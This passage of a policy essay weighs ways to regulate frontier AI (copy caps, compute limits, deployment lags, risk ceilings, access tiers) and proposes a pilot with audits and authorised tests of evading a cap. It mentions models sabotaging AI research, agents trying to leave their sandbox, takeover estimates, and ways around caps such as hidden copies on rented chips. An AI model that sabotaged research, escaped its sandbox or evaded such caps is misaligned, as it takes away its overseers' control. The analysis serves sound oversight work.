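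A lag would stop companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after its training finished. Customers might then get a new model before the company's own researchers did. The lag would also postpone a model's first chance to sabotage research or pass its own aims to its successor. To check compliance, auditors would have to judge from a model's activity whether it was helping with AI research. Lifland adds that they would have to make sure a company wasn't doing its research through the public version of its model or through a competitor's model.

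The last option is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below a limit such as 1% a month. Lifland and colleagues base that figure on a rough calculation. They suppose that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to beating the best experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time. They think good regulation could reduce the chance to about 40% without losing the lead to China. Dividing 40% across 18 months and three companies gives roughly 1% a month for each company. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

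Lifland and colleagues like the ceiling best in principle, because a company can meet it by making its models safer rather than by slowing down. But unlike a compute floor, which treats every company alike, the ceiling depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press the assessors for lenient estimates, and a government could use strict ones to punish a company it disliked.

IFP, an American think tank, proposes pacing that would begin only once automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk. Companies would then have an incentive to move resources into applications or into making that research safer. A cap on copies could have the same kind of trigger, so that it would not affect users until tests found a dangerous ability.

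### The 15% limit

In November, Dean and Larsen proposed replacing the floors with a single limit of 15% on the share of a company's computing power that could go to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The length of the delay depends on how much companies now spend on such research and how strongly computing power affects its speed.

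A formula from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a similar answer. It assumes that research speed grows as the square root of the computing power used for research, that a company's total computing power doubles every six months, and that the work would take 18 months at full speed. If a limit cuts the research share from x₀ to x, the work takes

12 × log₂[1 + M × (2^1.5 − 1)] months, where M = √(x₀ ÷ x).

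In Dean and Larsen's example, a company starts at 64%. Cutting that to 15% makes M about 2.07, so the work takes 27 months, a delay of nine months. The time less than doubles because the company's growing stock of chips makes up part of the loss. If speed grew only as the fourth root of computing power, the delay would be less than six months.

Dean and Larsen think a year is probably too short to prevent a takeover, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more lasting. Like a pause, the limit would increase the number of copies. In their illustration of a slightly looser limit, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, enough for about 2.7 times as many copies.

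A limit on computing power works better than a cap on copies for slowing research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI does all the labour and a hundredfold cut in copies reduces that labour tenfold, progress slows by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. A cut of only tenfold in all research computing power slows progress by a factor of about 5.3, because it reduces both the copies and the experiments. Both effects would be smaller if human researchers did some of the labour.

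*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* describes a rival design that combines a hard cap on research computing power, a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap, and a separate limit on each training run to guard against evasion. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, AI Futures Project researchers elifland and romeo (2026) judge a research limit about as good as a deployment lag or slightly better, and would ideally use both. The limit slows research immediately, while the lag has more effect later, when models are more capable. Under rules that only delay training runs, better methods pile up unused during the delay, and progress jumps when training resumes. Lifland calls this weakness a software overhang.

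### What models of these rules find

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has turned the AI Futures Project's judgements into two mathematical models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses one of them to test whether a regulator can promise both a monthly risk ceiling of about 4.9% and a delay of no more than 12 months. In this model, a company divides its chips among customers, capabilities research and safety research, and nobody knows how productive the safety research will be.

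In the main scenario, the final model would start out 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. If every chip went to safety research, each halving of the danger would take 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling would take at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is half as productive as that, reaching the ceiling takes 34 months, and no rule can keep both promises. If it is at least 69% as productive, one policy can keep both. Under that policy, the company spends a year on safety research alone while its stock of chips quadruples. It then follows its original research path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and puts the rest into safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8% or less, but customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years' service.

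Slowing down can increase risk. If safety research achieves nothing, the compute floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the lag raises it by 16.8, because the company spends longer with dangerous models. An early 12-month pause lowers it by 4.7 points, because the company resumes with more chips and passes through the most dangerous stage faster. A ceiling on monthly risk can still allow a high total risk. At 4.9% a month for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe could reach 77%.

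*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares taking chips for extra safety research from customers with taking them from capabilities research. If customers give up 11.5% of their service during the 18 months, and most of the extra safety work comes early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Taking some chips from capabilities research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point. For a company that already devotes more than about 64% of its chips to research, taking chips from capabilities research is a smaller sacrifice than taking them from customers. At least 73% of one laboratory's spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts.

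Both models start from guesses about risk, assume near-perfect enforcement, and treat the rival as a fixed deadline. Their biggest weakness for judging a cap is that danger in them depends on how capable a model is and how long it exists, but not on how many copies run. A rule that moves chips from research to customers therefore looks safer in these models than it would if each extra copy added danger.

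Barnett's July 2025 study instead used historical evidence from 36 innovations behind two open models. For each one, he read the paper that introduced it and added up the computation used in its experiments. About half would have been possible even if nobody could use more computation than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The study leaves out failed experiments, closed laboratories and post-training, and many of the papers didn't test their ideas at large scale. The computation used to develop innovations is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. By 2028, a typical innovation might need 1,000 H100s, so a cap at that level could slow progress.

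*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives more support to limits. It predicts that if computing power grows half as fast, the length of task that AI can complete will also grow half as fast. The relationship between training compute and task length fits that theory in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Two families are limited evidence, and they can't show how researchers would adapt to a cap. This result is compatible with the earlier one, because researchers may be able to find many good ideas with few chips but still need many chips to turn those ideas into much better models.

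### Limits on who may use a model and what it may do

Misuse depends less on the pace of research than on who has access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes three tiers of access. Anyone could use simple models for learning, even anonymously. More capable models would require registration, and approved organisations could use frontier models only under full logging. A regulator would assess each model's capability, independence, field of work, purpose and safety record, and the strictest result would decide its tier.

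The independence scale helps set limits on what a model may do. It runs from 0, for a model that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it runs. A provider could offer the same model to most customers at level 1, where a person confirms each use of a tool, and reserve level 4 for a few. Chatbot users would lose little. These limits fail if someone obtains the weights, since people have removed the safety training from an open model for less than $200.

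Limiting a model to a short list of approved users can be expensive. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean W. Ball, who argues that laboratories earn their margins in the few months after a model's release, before competitors catch up. Investors in $100 billion data centres also expect to serve the whole world, not just a hundred companies the government chooses. A low cap on copies would cause much the same loss.

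| Control | Harm it suits best | Ease of checking | Cost to users | Easiest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cap | A very large population of AIs | Hard, because it needs a live count | High once demand exceeds the cap | Switch to an uncapped model |
| Group cap | Large coordinated attacks and spreading errors | Very hard, because it needs a record of contacts | High only for users of large teams | Split a team across accounts |
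| Pause | Dangerous new capabilities | Easiest of the pacing rules | No better models, but more capacity | Train in secret |
| Compute floors or 15% limit | Very fast AI research | Moderate | Better models arrive later | Relabel research or rent chips elsewhere |
| Lag | AI that speeds up or sabotages AI research | Fairly hard | Low | Do research through a public model |
| Risk ceiling | Any catastrophe that assessors can foresee | Hardest | Depends on the assessment | Put pressure on the assessors |
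| Access limits | Misuse | Moderate | High for people without access | Use stolen keys or false identities |
| Limits on actions | Damage by agents | Moderate, but hard on customers' own machines | Low for most people | Connect tools the provider can't see |

A total cap is the best control only for the first harm in the table, and there is an easier or cheaper control for most of the others.

### Objections to a cap

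Critics can object that a cap counts a copy that translates a menu the same as one that controls a power station. Suppose 5% of copies have permission to do something seriously harmful, and cause nearly all the risk. Cutting those copies by 90% removes about 90% of the risk and affects only 4.5% of all copies. A total cap that cuts every kind of copy equally has to remove 90% of all copies to reduce the risk as much. Supporters can reply that limits on actions work only against dangers someone has foreseen, while a cap also limits the damage from surprises. That is a good reply for a low cap, but a cap of 200,000 is high enough to allow a surprise like the July break-in. The critics are right about chatbots, but for agents with risky permissions, a regulator can combine the two approaches by capping only those agents.

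A developer might also respond to a cap by making fewer, stronger copies. Weighting each copy by its speed and retesting models regularly would partly address this, but would not deal with the chips that a cap frees. In Gan's scenario, a company uses 45% of its chips for customers and 50% for capabilities research. If a cap halved the customers' copies and the company moved the spare chips into research, that share would rise to 72.5% and research would run about 20% faster. The cap would then bring the next, more dangerous model sooner, unless the regulator also limited computing power for research. Even with that limit, the spare chips would remain a hazard. Lifland and colleagues warn that computing power held back from capabilities research could fuel very rapid progress if an international agreement collapsed.

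Safety researchers and automated monitors need copies too. If a company with an internal cap of 2,000 copies gave 5% of them to safety work, its safety researchers would share 100. Gan's results suggest that the loss of safety research could outweigh the cap's benefits. The rule could reserve a quarter of the places for safety work, or allow extra copies on condition that the company published everything they produced. As with the compute floors, companies would gain little by hiding capabilities research there if they had to publish it. Confidential security work would need an exception, and companies would try to broaden it. The need for safety copies is therefore a decisive objection to a cap with no reserve, but not to caps in general.

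The hardest objection to a cap is that it favours rivals who don't adopt one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, answers a similar objection to pacing. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, so it could slow down and still keep up. Moving fast can also waste time. OpenAI lost weeks to months this way, through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months, but think China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models.

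Parrack's argument doesn't support a total cap, however, because it relies on the United States slowing its research while running far more AI workers than China. Parrack estimates that if China used half its computing power for research and American laboratories each matched that, the United States would have about 17 times as much computing power as China left for running AI. A strict national cap would give up that advantage. This objection is much weaker against a group cap, or against a cap on one dangerous model that China can't yet match.

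### A programme for testing a cap

A government could learn more by trying a cap on one model than by debating it further. Lifland and colleagues also recommend pilots for pacing rules, starting with a requirement to devote a minimum of 5 to 20% of computing power to safety research. A six-month pilot of a cap could use the tests below, which have made-up thresholds for illustration. The cap should be low enough that some customers are turned away, or the pilot will show nothing about its effects.

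Once a week, at an unannounced time, auditors should pick 299 running streams at random and look them up in the provider's log. They should also start 100 copies of their own through customer accounts, cloud partners and research machines, and check that all 100 appear in the log.

Meanwhile, a separate team of authorised testers should try to exceed the cap, using harmless tasks. They could:

- start copies from hundreds of accounts at the same moment
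- cut the link between two regions that are both close to their limits
- crash the counter
- have agents start helpers through features the counter may not cover
- load the weights directly onto research computers
- run copies on rented chips and leave them out of the company's records

The last attempt tests one of the attacks that most worry Dean and Larsen. For each attempt, the testers should record the largest excess over the cap and how long the provider took to notice it. If 30 attempts of one kind all fail, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten such attempts would succeed. A determined attacker may think of a method the testers didn't try, so the testers should change their methods each month.

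Shutdown drills should begin with simulated customers and then move to the real service when demand is low. In each drill, the provider lowers the cap from 200,000 copies to 50,000 and measures how soon the surplus copies stop, how many restart elsewhere, and how many tasks leave damaged data. Hospitals and emergency services should keep their access throughout. Once the provider has passed the planned drills, the regulator should order one without warning the operations staff.

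To measure how much use a cap shifts to uncapped models, the provider could give a lower limit to a random tenth of its customers. If their use falls by 1,000 copies, and surveys and figures from hosting companies suggest that they run 600 more copies of uncapped models, about 60% of the blocked use has moved. Criminals won't answer surveys, so the regulator would need separate estimates for them.

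The pilot also has to test whether the cap reduces harm. Serious incidents are too rare to show a change, but near misses, such as an agent trying to leave its sandbox, may be common enough. Suppose the provider turns the cap on and off in alternate months, and records 40 near misses in a month without it and 20 in a month with it. Chance would typically produce a difference of about √(40 + 20), or 8, so a difference of 20 would be fairly strong evidence that the cap reduces near misses. The regulator should compare this fall with the fall in copies. If copies halve and near misses barely change, the cap is mostly turning away harmless users.

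| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| More than 1% of copies are missing from the count after two rounds of repairs | Replace the cap with a limit on chip-hours |
| More than one attempt in ten still exceeds the cap by 10% after the same repairs | Repeal it |
| The surplus copies take more than five minutes to stop | Fix the shutdown system and repeat the drill |
| Blocked users cause at least as much risk with other models | Repeal the cap, or extend it to hosting companies |
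| Copies fall by half but near misses fall by less than a tenth | Repeal the cap and limit risky actions instead |
| Access or action limits reduce near misses as much and turn away fewer people | Replace the cap with those limits |
| An open model matches the capped one on the dangerous ability | End the cap unless hosting companies also enforce it |

The regulator should publish these thresholds before the pilot starts, because providers that are losing sales and officials who fought for the cap will want to interpret the results in their own favor. The law could also end the cap after a year unless the regulator publishes the results and gives reasons for renewing it.
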